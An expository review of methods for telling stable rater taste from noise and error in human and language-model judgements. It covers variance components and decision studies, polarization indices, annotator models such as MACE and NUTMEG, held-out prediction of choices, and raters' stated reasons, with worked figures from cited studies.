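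A reliable average rating of art can differ widely from individual taste. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016), 95 women rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 faces on a seven-point scale, then did so again a week later. The variance shares for the half who rated according to their own taste were as follows:

| | Artworks | Faces |
|---|---|---|
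| Picture (shared taste) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Picture-by-rater interaction (private taste) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Rater severity | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Error | 22.6% | 18.2% |

The rest came from differences between the two sessions. For artworks, private taste accounted for almost three times as much variance as shared taste, and the ratings of any two people correlated at only about 0.2. Yet Cronbach's alpha, which measures the reliability of the average rating, was 0.92. These results are consistent, because the formula above also gives 0.92 for the estimated components and 48 raters. A leaderboard of the artworks would have been highly repeatable but a poor guide to what any one woman liked.

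### Choosing the numbers of raters and occasions

A *decision study* uses the estimated variance components in the reliability formula to predict how reliable other designs would be. The pilot study needs at least two rating occasions to separate taste (T) from error (E), but the main study may need only one.

| Design | High-taste study | High-error study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rater, one occasion | 0.09 | 0.09 |
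| 1 rater, a very large number of occasions | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 25 raters, one occasion | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 25 raters, two occasions | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 50 raters, one occasion | 0.83 | 0.83 |

New raters are always at least as useful as the same number of repeated scores, because they reduce both the taste term, T/n, and the error term, E/nk, while repeated scores reduce only the error term. To reach a reliability of 0.80, either study needs 40 raters if each rater scores once. If each rater scores twice, the high-taste study needs 36 raters and the high-error study needs 24.

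Repeats become worthwhile when recruiting raters is expensive. If recruiting a rater costs c times as much as paying them for one round of scoring, the best number of rounds per rater is about √(cE/T). With c = 4, that is one round in the high-taste study and four in the high-error study. There, 16 raters scoring four times would reach 0.80 for the cost of 128 rounds, compared with 200 for 40 raters scoring once. The calculation assumes that a rater's errors are independent between rounds, which fails if raters remember their earlier scores.

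These figures apply to ranking the notes. If a company will release only notes that average at least 4, the absolute level matters too, and the denominator should also include S/n. With 25 raters and one occasion, adding this term lowers the predicted coefficient from 0.71 to 0.64. Kishore calls the version for rankings the *generalizability coefficient* and the version for absolute scores the *dependability coefficient*.

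The calculation also depends on which raters the result should apply to. In Kishore's simulation, three language models score 120 written requests using four wordings of the same instructions, with five runs for each combination of model and wording. Repeated runs of one combination agree closely (median alpha 0.93), but the generalizability coefficient for a single run is only 0.74 because other models and wordings would rank the requests differently. Five runs of one combination raise the coefficient to 0.78, while four runs spread over two models and two wordings raise it to 0.88. One run of each of the twelve combinations gives 0.93 if the claim covers other models of the same kind, and 0.98 if it covers only these three.

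### Studies of people and of automated judges

In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three fluent Bangla speakers scored how well emojis from eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences, giving 6,960 scores. Differences in how severely raters scored accounted for 29.1% of the variance across the random sources, and raters' different responses to particular sentences accounted for another 22.9%. The residual was 32.6%, which combines error with taste for individual outputs because each person scored each output only once.

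The differences between the eight models accounted for only 0.7% of the total sum of squares. A test that generalises to other raters must compare these differences with the model-by-rater interaction, and this comparison gives no evidence that the models differ (F = 0.59, p = 0.76). The conventional test compares them with the residual instead, which makes them highly significant (F = 18.62). With so few raters, one person could change the ranking. Claude 3 Haiku came third overall, but first without one rater and last without another.

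Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, compared two trained raters with seven language models on 120 texts by 30 learners of Chinese. For a design with two raters and two tasks of each type, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for models. On the story-writing tasks, the residual variance was 0.068 for people and 0.311 for models. Each rater and model scored each text only once, so the models' larger residual variance could reflect lasting disagreement between them or variation that would change on another run.

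Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, could separate the two because 12 automated judges each scored 977 Brazilian student essays three times. The variance shares were:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Essay and its prompt | 60.2% |
| Judge severity | 16.7% |
| Judge-by-essay interaction | 14.3% |
| Judge-by-prompt interaction | 1.0% |
| Variation between repeated scores | 7.8% |

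About two thirds of the disagreement over particular essays was therefore stable. The essays' share of the rating variance depends on how much the sample varied in quality, and Sunkavalli deliberately chose essays from across the range of human scores.

When the evaluator is a model, the researcher partly controls the error component. Sunkavalli ran the judges at a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness to their answers, and estimates that this caused 38% to 100% of the variation between a judge's repeated scores. Averaging repeated scores made a judge more consistent but did not correct its persistent errors. On three of four sets of English essays, even the best judge was further from the human scores than two trained people were from each other.

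In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three automated judges assessed the safety of 141 answers from four language models. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the benchmark's average score, and the interaction between judge and answer accounted for 16.7%. Averaging had already shrunk many of the other components, so these shares are not comparable with Sunkavalli's, which are for single scores. Variation between repeated runs was large for individual answers but contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in the average.

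Messing's decision study found that using three judges and three wordings of the instructions, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Going up to five wordings and eight repeated runs would cut it by only another 5% or so, at 120 times the original cost.

*Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) also used models as judges. Its variance analysis covered 330 combinations of 11 models with different instructions and answer formats. These combinations rated the symptoms of 189 people from interviews. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variance in ratings, and stable differences between the people accounted for 10.5%. The dependability of a single combination was only 0.11. Averaging over all 11 models, five wordings and three formats raised it to only 0.53.

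### Where the estimates can mislead

The estimate of a variance can be negative even though the variance itself cannot. If raters have no stable tastes, the interaction and residual mean squares have the same expected value, so the estimate of T will fall below zero about half the time. Song and colleagues replaced negative estimates with zero, which is common practice. Because this biases the estimate upwards on average, a study should report which estimates it replaced and give a confidence interval.

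Negative variance estimates also matter for decision studies. Sadab and Sakhawat project that 27 raters would bring the reliability of their model ranking to 0.8. But their mean square for models (11.85) is smaller than their mean square for the model-by-rater interaction (20.25), so the standard formula gives a negative variance for models. Their projection matches a calculation that instead uses the observed spread of the eight average scores, which includes the error that more raters would reduce. If the true variance between models is close to zero, even several hundred raters might not produce a reliable ranking.

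Small samples make the other components uncertain too. Kishore's simulation had only three models, and the 95% confidence interval for the variance in their severity ran from 0.020 to 4.136 around an estimate of 0.077. The number of outputs matters just as much. With 20 notes in the high-taste study, a 95% interval for O runs from about 0.02 to 0.13, so the reliability of the 25-rater average could be from about 0.52 to 0.86. A pilot with four notes would give almost no information about O.

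The method also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Suppose a strict rater gives three notes 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient rater with the same opinion gives them 4, 5 and 5 because the scale ends there. The analysis records an interaction although the two have the same taste. This may have happened in the emoji study, where one rater's scores averaged 4.35 out of 5. A rater who uses the whole scale and one who uses only the middle will also produce an interaction, even if they rank the notes identically. Kishore recommends reporting the distribution of scores and checking the results against a model designed for ordered categories.

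The largest risk for a study of taste is that the interaction includes any lasting difference in how raters respond to particular outputs, even if the difference doesn't come from taste. In the emoji study, one rater's score rose by 0.33 points for each extra emoji, a second rater's rose by 0.09, and the third's did not rise. The first rater may have liked longer answers or taken "how well the emojis captured the emotion" to mean how much of the emotion they covered.

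A mistake that a rater makes repeatedly also ends up in the interaction. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who lacks medical knowledge and twice labels a true claim about vitamin D as false. In the paper's framework, such a difference is an error if the question has one right answer, but if the question is a matter of values or interpretation, each rater can have a separate true answer.

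The wording of a question can change the interaction's share. Leder and colleagues asked the other half of the participants in the art study to rate the pictures as other people would. The interaction's share in this group was 38.2% for artworks and 19.2% for faces, compared with 46.5% and 25.7% among participants who reported their own taste. So people had lasting disagreements even about what others would like. If raters of the condolence notes aren't told whether to judge by their own taste or the colleague's, T will include the effect of that ambiguity. Giving clearer instructions to a random half of the raters would test this. If T is much smaller in that half, some of the apparent taste came from the original wording.

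## Finding groups of raters with shared tastes

The output-by-rater interaction measures how much raters' lasting preferences differ, but not whether raters fall into groups with shared tastes. Half the raters might always want a prayer in a condolence note while the other half never do, or every rater might have a unique taste. Two styles of note would satisfy everyone in the first case but not in the second. To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to compare raters with one another over several outputs, preferably from many prompts.

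### Camps and scattered rankings

Suppose 48 raters each rank the four condolence notes from best to worst. There are 24 possible rankings. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2023) defines three indices that describe such a set of rankings.

The *agreement index* takes each pair of notes and finds the gap between the share of raters who prefer one and the share who prefer the other. It then averages the gaps over all six pairs. The other two indices use the *swap distance* between two rankings, which is the number of pairs that they put in opposite orders. For four notes it runs from 0 to 6. Let κ₁ be the total distance from the raters to the single ranking that fits them best. Let κ₂ be the total when there are two reference rankings and each rater counts only the distance to the nearer one, and so on for κ₃ and beyond. With n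 raters and six pairs,

polarization = 2(κ₁ − κ₂) / 6n

diversity = (κ₁ + κ₂/2 + κ₃/3 + …) / 6n

Polarization is high when a second reference ranking brings the raters much closer. Diversity is high when even many reference rankings leave a good deal of distance. The definitions give these values for four invented sets of rankings:

| Rankings from 48 raters | First choices for A, B, C, D | Agreement | Diversity | Polarization |
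|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rank ABCD | 48, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 rank ABCD, 24 rank DCBA | 24, 0, 0, 24 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 12 each rank ABCD, BADC, CDAB, DCBA | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Two raters for each of the 24 rankings | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.39 |

In the second row, any single reference ranking is an average of three swaps away from the raters' rankings, so κ₁ is 144. Two reference rankings fit everyone exactly, so κ₂ is 0 and polarization is 1. In the last row, κ₁ is also 144, but the best two reference rankings still leave a total distance of 88.

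The last three rows all have an agreement of zero, because every forced choice between two notes would split 24 to 24. According to Faliszewski and colleagues, some earlier researchers used one minus the agreement index to measure diversity, and others used it to measure polarization. It can't measure both, since it has the same value when raters form two opposed camps as when they form none. The first choices don't distinguish the last two rows either.

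The polarization in the last row is 0.39 even though its raters form no camps, because every ranking has its exact reverse among the 24. This value shrinks as the number of outputs grows, to 0.23 for eight and 0.13 for twenty, so a study with four outputs should compare its result with 0.39 instead of zero. A high diversity value is also ambiguous, because 48 indifferent raters who ranked the notes at random would produce values close to those in the last row.

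### When raters mark every acceptable output

A ranking forces raters to order notes they may find equally good. If they mark every acceptable note instead, their answers are approval votes. *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues, 2026) adapts the three indices to this format.

The simplest agreement index is the gap between the share of raters who accept a note and the share who reject it, averaged over the notes. If all forty raters in the original example accept all four notes, the index is 1, even though their first choices split 11, 10, 10 and 9.

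However, the index depends too much on how many notes people accept. If the raters form four camps of ten and each camp accepts only its own note, every note has 10 acceptances and 30 rejections. The index then gives an agreement of 0.5, even though no two camps accept the same note. The paper therefore also considers an index that adjusts for the acceptance rate. It counts how often raters depart from the majority verdict on each note and divides this by roughly the largest count possible at that rate. In this example, the majority rejects every note and each rater departs from it once, which is as often as possible, so agreement is 0.

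One way to measure polarization is to split the raters into two like-minded groups and compare agreement within the groups with agreement overall. The paper tested three such indices on artificial elections with 60 voters and 60 candidates. All three were 1.00 when voters formed two separate camps of equal size, and at most 0.18 when voters approved candidates at random. But one index rose to 0.37 when the random voters also differed in how many candidates they approved. Differences in leniency can therefore look a little like camps, and with only four outputs there is less information to tell the two apart.

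### What other prompts add

Opposed camps and random clicking can produce the same split vote on one prompt. A study can tell them apart if each rater votes on many prompts and it records who cast each vote. Suppose 40 raters each make 100 forced choices between a note with a prayer and a secular one. They form two camps of 20 with opposite tastes, and each rater follows the camp's taste 80% of the time. Two raters from the same camp will agree on about 68% of prompts, and two from different camps on about 32%. The average over all 780 pairs is close to 50%, as it would be if everyone clicked at random. But two random clickers would agree on 68 or more of the 100 prompts only about once in five thousand pairs.

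With ten prompts, shared tastes are hard to distinguish from random clicking. Two raters who click at random agree on at least seven of the ten prompts 17% of the time, so about 130 of the 780 pairs would look like people with similar tastes.

Raters who don't fall into groups aren't necessarily careless. Forty people with firm but unrelated tastes would agree with one another about half the time, as would forty people clicking at random. Telling the two apart requires repeated judgements or a way to predict each person's choices from the texts.

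### One right answer, or one for each group

Many researchers use statistical models to find careless annotators without an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed their model for patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently. The method starts with a guess at the true answers and uses it to estimate how often each observer records one answer when another is true. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

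MACE, which Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, has fewer parameters. It assumes that each answer arises as follows:

1. The item has one true label.
2. The annotator either tries or "spams". The probability of trying is that annotator's competence.
3. An annotator who tries always gives the true label.
4. An annotator who spams ignores the item and picks a label according to a personal habit, such as usually choosing the first option.

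MACE estimates annotators' competence well when there is a right answer. On three language tasks with expert labels, its estimates correlated with annotators' actual accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91. An annotator's average Cohen's kappa with the others correlated with accuracy at between 0.13 and 0.80. Hovy and colleagues also point out that the common practice of dropping the annotators who agree least with the rest has no natural stopping point until one annotator remains, because dropping the worst outlier always raises agreement.

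Both models go wrong when raters' tastes differ. If 24 raters always prefer the note with a prayer and 16 always prefer the secular one, MACE will take the majority's choice as the true label. The 16 never give that label, so their estimated competence will be close to zero. The Dawid and Skene model can instead learn that these 16 raters reliably give the wrong answer, and then count each of their votes for the secular note as evidence for the one with the prayer. If the two groups were equal in size, the data could not determine which was right, and either model could pick either answer.

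Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, change one assumption of MACE. Each item has a separate true label for each group of annotators:

1. For every item and every group, the model draws a true label, with all labels equally likely.
2. For every annotator and item, it draws whether the annotator is spamming.
3. An annotator who is not spamming gives the true label of their own group.
4. An annotator who is spamming picks a label from their own habitual mix.

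Fitting the model to real answers works backward through these steps to estimate a label for each group and a competence for each annotator. In the example above, the secular group could keep its own label and its members could receive high competence estimates, as long as the researcher had recorded which raters belonged to it.

To test NUTMEG, Ivey and colleagues simulated 500 items with two possible labels and 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Each item received five labels, so an annotator gave about 17 on average. Across the runs, the groups truly differed on anywhere from none to all of the items, and the average rate of spamming ranged from 0 to 25%. NUTMEG's estimates of annotators' competence correlated with the true values at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE. As the groups disagreed on more items, MACE and the other single-answer methods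 recovered the minority's labels less accurately, while NUTMEG recovered most of them.

The simulated data suited NUTMEG, because members of a group had identical opinions and the model was given each member's group. On real ratings of politeness, grouped by demographic traits such as age and gender, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's answers better than classifiers trained on majority votes or raw labels. On ratings of offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues interpret this to mean that opinions did not vary systematically between the groups.

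### Where the groups come from

Demographic groups are convenient, but their members may not share a taste. Ivey and colleagues note that demographic traits explain much of the variation in some datasets and little in others. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) found considerable variation within groups of annotators as well as between them. NUTMEG treats a rater whose taste differs from the rest of their group as a spammer, just as MACE treats a minority. It treats an indifferent rater the same way, because it counts any departure from the group's label as spam.

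Small groups are hard to study even when the labels are right. If a fifth of annotators belong to the minority and five people label each item, about a third of items will have no minority label. When an item has only one minority label, the model has little evidence for whether an unusual answer reflects the group's opinion or a lapse. In a second simulation, five labels per item were enough to recover a minority's labels with 92% accuracy when the group made up 30% of annotators. When it made up 10%, more than 15 labels per item would have been needed. Recruiting more members of the small group is cheaper than collecting more labels from everyone.

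Researchers can also infer groups from the votes themselves. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, computed the agreement between every two annotators and clustered those who agreed most. In a dataset of sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin, this sorted eleven annotators into clusters of three, three and five. The researchers set the number of clusters in advance, using the smallest number of annotators per item, which depends on the study's design rather than on how many opinions there are. The same procedure would sort eleven people who answered at random into three clusters. Clustering improved the researchers' classifiers, but they scored the results against majority labels, so the improvement is weak evidence that annotators in different clusters hold different views.

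Short rankings can make it impossible to identify groups of raters. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equal groups, one ranking four outputs ABCD and the other BADC. If each rater sees only three of the outputs, the results are the same as for groups with the rankings ABDC and BACD. More generally, in a standard model of rankings where each group has its own scores for the outputs, different sets of k groups can produce identical data when raters rank 2k − 1 outputs or fewer, so four outputs are too few to guarantee that three groups can be identified. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes a similar proof for pairwise comparisons. These results apply to rankings considered separately, and following the same raters across prompts supplies some of the missing information.

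Li and colleagues' solution is to generate extra outputs and assume that raters would rank them last. In their data, a scoring model placed over 81% of the extra outputs below the originals. Assuming that extra outputs rank last would undermine a study of equally good outputs, where an extra output may be as good as the rest.

Even with enough data per rater, similar groups are hard to separate. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) generated data from known groups of preferences and tried to recover them. This worked in most conditions but failed when noise dominated or when there were many groups with highly correlated preferences. NUTMEG also struggles with similar groups, overestimating disagreement between them when there is hardly any. A few stray answers are enough to create an apparent difference, and spamming makes this worse.

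Sparse votes can exaggerate differences between users. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked language models separately for each user and compared these rankings with the ranking for everyone. The average correlation was 0.04 with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each language model's strength from pairwise votes, and 0.43 with Elo ratings. The paper takes the low correlations as evidence that users' preferences diverge. However, a ranking based on a handful of votes would be mostly noise even if all users had the same taste, and the large gap between the two methods suggests that this noise affects the results.

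### Predicting choices the model has not seen

A more demanding test of apparent taste is to hide some of a rater's choices, fit a model to the rest and predict the hidden ones. A model can fit random clicks after the fact, but they won't help it predict the hidden choices. In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) split each annotator's labels into five parts and predicted each part from the other four. On a dataset of 177 items labelled by 34 people, the Dawid and Skene model, which estimates a separate error pattern for each annotator, predicted worse than a model that treated all annotators as equally able. Its average log probability per item was −1.19, against −0.75 for the simpler model (values nearer zero are better). Almost all of the annotators were highly accurate, so the individual error patterns largely reflected noise.

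A test of taste should compare a model trained on the rater's own choices with models trained on other people's. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *TIGER*. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated the same 2,000 research ideas, five for each of 400 requests. A separate reward model learned from each rater's scores on 320 requests, then predicted which of two ideas the rater had scored higher on the other 80.

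| Whose ratings the model predicted | Trained on that researcher | Trained on the other researcher | Trained on a language model's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4% to 67.1% |
| Second researcher | 80.0% | 74.6% | 45.8% to 62.0% |

The two researchers therefore shared most of what was predictable about their tastes. Using a researcher's own data improved prediction by about five points for the second researcher and two for the first. There were at most 800 pairs of ideas to predict, so the two-point gain could easily be due to chance. Both researchers differed much more from the language models than from each other. If the researchers had simply been erratic, no model could have predicted either of them this well.

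Typical users supply far less data. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) predicted users' choices in LMArena's votes (a median of 7 comparisons per user) and in PRISM, an international survey (a median of 22). They kept only comparisons on which automated judges disagreed. Showing a judge based on Llama 3.3 70B some of the user's earlier choices raised its accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on LMArena and from 54.4% to 57.8% on PRISM. The margins of error were about four points on LMArena and one point on PRISM, so only the PRISM gain is clear.

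These percentages look poor next to 100%, but nobody could predict an inconsistent rater perfectly. If r is the repeat rate and raters without a preference choose evenly, the best possible accuracy lies between r and

(1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

The ceiling on prediction accuracy equals the repeat rate, r, if each choice is either completely stable or completely random, and is highest if all choices are equally unstable. With the 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ceiling is between 68% and 80%. A study that collects repeated choices can compare its prediction accuracy with this range.

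Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran a harder version of the test with 530 participants who returned two years after the PRISM survey. Each held blind conversations with four models, including one tuned on that person's earlier ratings and one tuned on everyone's pooled ratings. Participants preferred both to a generic model, but the personal data added only a marginal gain over the pooled data. This may mean that they shared much of their taste, that about 46 ratings per person were too few to learn from, or that some tastes had changed in the meantime.

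Two precautions make held-out prediction more convincing. One is to hide whole prompts, as Gu and colleagues did, to test whether the tastes found by the model carry over to new prompts. The other is to shuffle the votes on each prompt among the raters and repeat the whole analysis. Shuffling preserves every vote total but breaks the link between a rater's choices on different prompts. If the groups found in the real data predict hidden votes no better than those found in the shuffled data, there is no reason to believe the groups are real.

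Successful prediction shows only that a rater is systematic. Someone who always clicks on the left or always picks the longer note is easier to predict than someone with a subtle taste for tact, so a fair baseline should include position and length. This baseline can't correct for a rater who consistently misreads the instructions, because the misreading also affects their choices on the hidden prompts.

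## What raters' reasons reveal

A rater who consistently disagrees with the others may be misreading the prompt or may have unusual taste. Repeated votes can't show which, but the rater's reasons sometimes can. Someone who chose condolence note A "because you asked for a poem" has misread the prompt, while someone who chose it "because it offers a prayer" has probably expressed a taste. Researchers can ask raters for their reasons, or they can read the outputs and infer what divided the raters, which is easier but less direct.

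### Causes inferred from the outputs

In *Diverging Preferences* (ICML 2025), Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the outputs. They used two datasets of mostly real user requests. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs of outputs, marking a slight preference, a significant preference or a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both outputs in each of about 12,000 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers counted a one-point gap between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

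A pair counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which output was better, unless every answer was a tie or a slight preference. About 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. The researchers developed a list of ten causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset, and three of the researchers then assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
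|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | One output complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements, broken text and other errors | 14% | 24% |

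In one example of disagreement over verbosity, the prompt was a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the outputs were 356 and 53 words long. In an example involving an underspecified prompt, the model was told to pretend to be a database server. In one output it described itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command line and waited for input.

The columns add up to 161% and 162%, so the average pair had about 1.6 causes. Some causes overlap by definition, since "safety" is a reason for refusing and "both refuse" describes what the outputs did. The researchers' agreement with each other was moderate. Cohen's kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62.

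### Is most of the disagreement more than noise?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect "individual predilections" and not errors by raters. This matters for training, because reward models tend to pick a clear winner even when raters disagree. But the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests, because the researchers assigned causes to the disagreements without asking the raters. They could see that one answer about necklaces was seven times as long as the other, but not whether any rater chose an answer because of its length. It would help to compare these pairs with ones on which raters agreed. If both groups differ in length equally often, length doesn't explain the disagreement.

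Careless answers could also produce many diverging pairs. Suppose all careful raters significantly prefer A, but 20% of answers are random clicks, half of them for B. At least one of four raters will then choose B on 34% of pairs, close to the 39% in MultiPref. With 10% random clicks, this falls to 19%. A researcher who read these pairs would still find differences in length or format that seemed to explain the disagreement. With 20% random clicks, about 85% of the diverging pairs would be three-to-one splits, so the share of even splits would help show how much of the disagreement carelessness could explain.

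The researchers dropped pairs with only ties and slight preferences, where raters were most likely to be indifferent, so the frequencies cannot show how much of all disagreement comes from indifference. One significant preference was enough to keep a pair. The best candidates for opposed tastes are the pairs in which both outputs received a significant preference. These were only 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, or about 28% and 62% of the diverging ones.

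Not every cause in the table is a matter of taste. Raters may interpret an underspecified prompt differently, or one rater may notice a false statement that another misses. The study shows that diverging pairs usually contain something reasonable people could disagree about, but researchers would need repeated judgements or the raters' own reasons to find out whether the raters did disagree about it.

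### Asking raters to check their own reasons

For VariErr, Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected reasons from the raters. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items, choosing one or more labels per item and explaining each choice in one sentence. At least a month later, they judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations made sense for its label. The explanations were anonymous and included their own.

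A label on an item counts as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accept their own explanation. The annotators gave 878 different labels across the 500 items, or 1.76 per item. Of these, 129 were errors by this rule, and the remaining 1.5 per item were valid variation. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed labels that annotators had rejected in their own work. It reached 0.69 when they instead kept only labels with an explanation that most of the other annotators accepted, though such a filter is almost bound to raise agreement.

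Annotators sometimes rejected their own explanations when most of their colleagues accepted them. One item stated that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and asked whether it follows that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" because the text gives a price in cents. This annotator later rejected that explanation, although two of the other three accepted it. Of the 100 labels with the fewest approvals from other annotators, the authors judged 47 to be errors, compared with about 15 in a random 100.

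The procedure can count errors as valid variation and valid answers as errors. An annotator who makes the same mistake in both rounds will approve it, while another may abandon a defensible answer after reading three explanations that contradict it. Removing the names makes the second problem less likely but does not prevent it.

Chew and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, point out that the annotators wrote their explanations while labelling rather than reconstructing them afterwards. Reasons given later may be less reliable. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked nine experts who had already scored business proposals to describe their criteria, then edited a language model to imitate each expert's scores. Adding the stated criteria to a description of the expert's background made the imitation less accurate for seven experts and more accurate for only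 one. The researchers suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they cannot put into words, and that some of their criteria may be later rationalisations. But the editing technique may simply have made poor use of the extra text.

### Adapting VariErr to preferences

Weber-Genzel and colleagues expect their method to work for other tasks but tried it only on inference. Using it to compare outputs would require several changes. Inference labels have definitions, so one rater can object that another's explanation doesn't support the label. Raters can't reject "I find A warmer" that way, but they could check whether the reason is true of the outputs and relevant to the question. The table shows how this might work if raters had to pick the note that would comfort the colleague more.

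| Reason for choosing A | True of the notes? | Relevant to the question? | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It offers a prayer." | Yes | Yes | Taste |
| "B names the wrong relative." (It does not.) | No | Yes | Misreading |
| "It has better punctuation." | Yes | No | Misunderstood instructions |
| "Both are fine, so I took the one on the left." | Yes | No | Indifference |

The definition of an error would have to change as well. In VariErr, a label counts as valid if at least one annotator stands by their explanation for it. Nearly every output has at least one sincere supporter, so under this rule hardly any preferences would count as errors. Researchers studying preferences should instead judge each rater's vote separately. They should also let raters answer that they have no reason to prefer either output, or indifferent raters will invent one. In the later round, raters should choose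 again and review their reasons, because someone may still think A is warmer but now prefer B.

Collecting reasons in this way is slow. Each VariErr annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly five minutes per item. For a large study, it is more realistic to collect reasons for only a random sample of pairs.

### Judging one criterion at a time

A cheaper option is to ask raters about particular qualities. Suppose the forty raters who split 20 to 20 between A and B also say which note is warmer and which is more tactful. The same overall split could occur with quite different answers to these two questions.

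| Warmer | More tactful | Better overall | Probable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 36 to 4 | B, 36 to 4 | 20 to 20 | Raters weigh warmth and tact differently |
| A, 36 to 4 | A, 36 to 4 | 20 to 20 | Something other than warmth and tact divides them |
| 20 to 20 | 20 to 20 | 20 to 20 | The notes hardly differ in warmth or tact, raters understand the words differently, or they were careless |

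If a statistical analysis has already found groups of raters, these answers can also help to show what each group wants.

In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories by language models. For each pair, they had to choose one story overall and one on each of five criteria, such as empathy and narrative complexity. Agreement on the overall choice was close to chance, with an alpha of 0.038. The paper argues that the students were careful but weighed the criteria differently. For six of the seven, the overall choice matched the closest criterion with a kappa of 0.47 to 0.83, and the criteria that best predicted that choice varied from student to student.

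The students disagreed even about individual criteria, such as which story was more complex or showed more empathy. Alpha was only 0.018 for narrative complexity and no higher than 0.186 for any criterion. Different weights are therefore not the main explanation for their overall disagreement. A student whose answers on the criteria match their overall choice may still have been careless. Someone who always clicked on the left would match perfectly, as would someone who liked one story and ticked it for everything.

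The paper also cites three pairs on which all seven students agreed as evidence that they could recognise a clear difference. Seven people clicking at random would all agree on about one pair in 64, so they would agree on three or more of 60 pairs about 7% of the time.

The students' response times and 112 written comments are better evidence of care. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair, and their comments often praised different qualities, such as clear narration or emotional immediacy. So the students probably did read the stories. They may have had different tastes, understood the criteria differently, or seen little difference in quality between the stories. The paper acknowledges that a forced choice could have hidden that last possibility.

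### When the rubric is at fault

Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, developed a way to find faults in a rubric before using it to produce final labels. Their rubric sorted sentences from commercial documents into four categories by the kind of benefit or requirement, if any, each offered a buyer. Five language models answered nine yes-or-no questions about each of 4,699 sentences. For each question, the researchers counted how often the models split three to two among the sentences that received at least one "yes".

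Near-even splits were most common on whether a sentence states a mandatory requirement, at 38%, compared with 23% on perceived quality. Rair and colleagues blame the word "mandatory", which could mean required by law, by contract or in practice. A tighter definition would address that.

They also found that the categories overlapped. Of the sentences that fitted any category of benefit or requirement, 45% fitted at least two, although the task allowed only one. Raters can agree that a sentence describes a product as both faster and more intuitive, yet put it in different categories. The rubric needs a rule for choosing between categories, or it should allow more than one, because a better definition of "faster" would not resolve this kind of disagreement.

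Five human experts then labelled 389 of the sentences. They split most often between performance and user experience, the two categories that had also overlapped most for the models. This supports the finding about overlapping categories but does not test the explanation for "mandatory", because the experts chose categories and did not answer the nine questions. Rair and colleagues also caution that an even split may reflect legitimate differences of interpretation, which their method cannot distinguish from a vague criterion.

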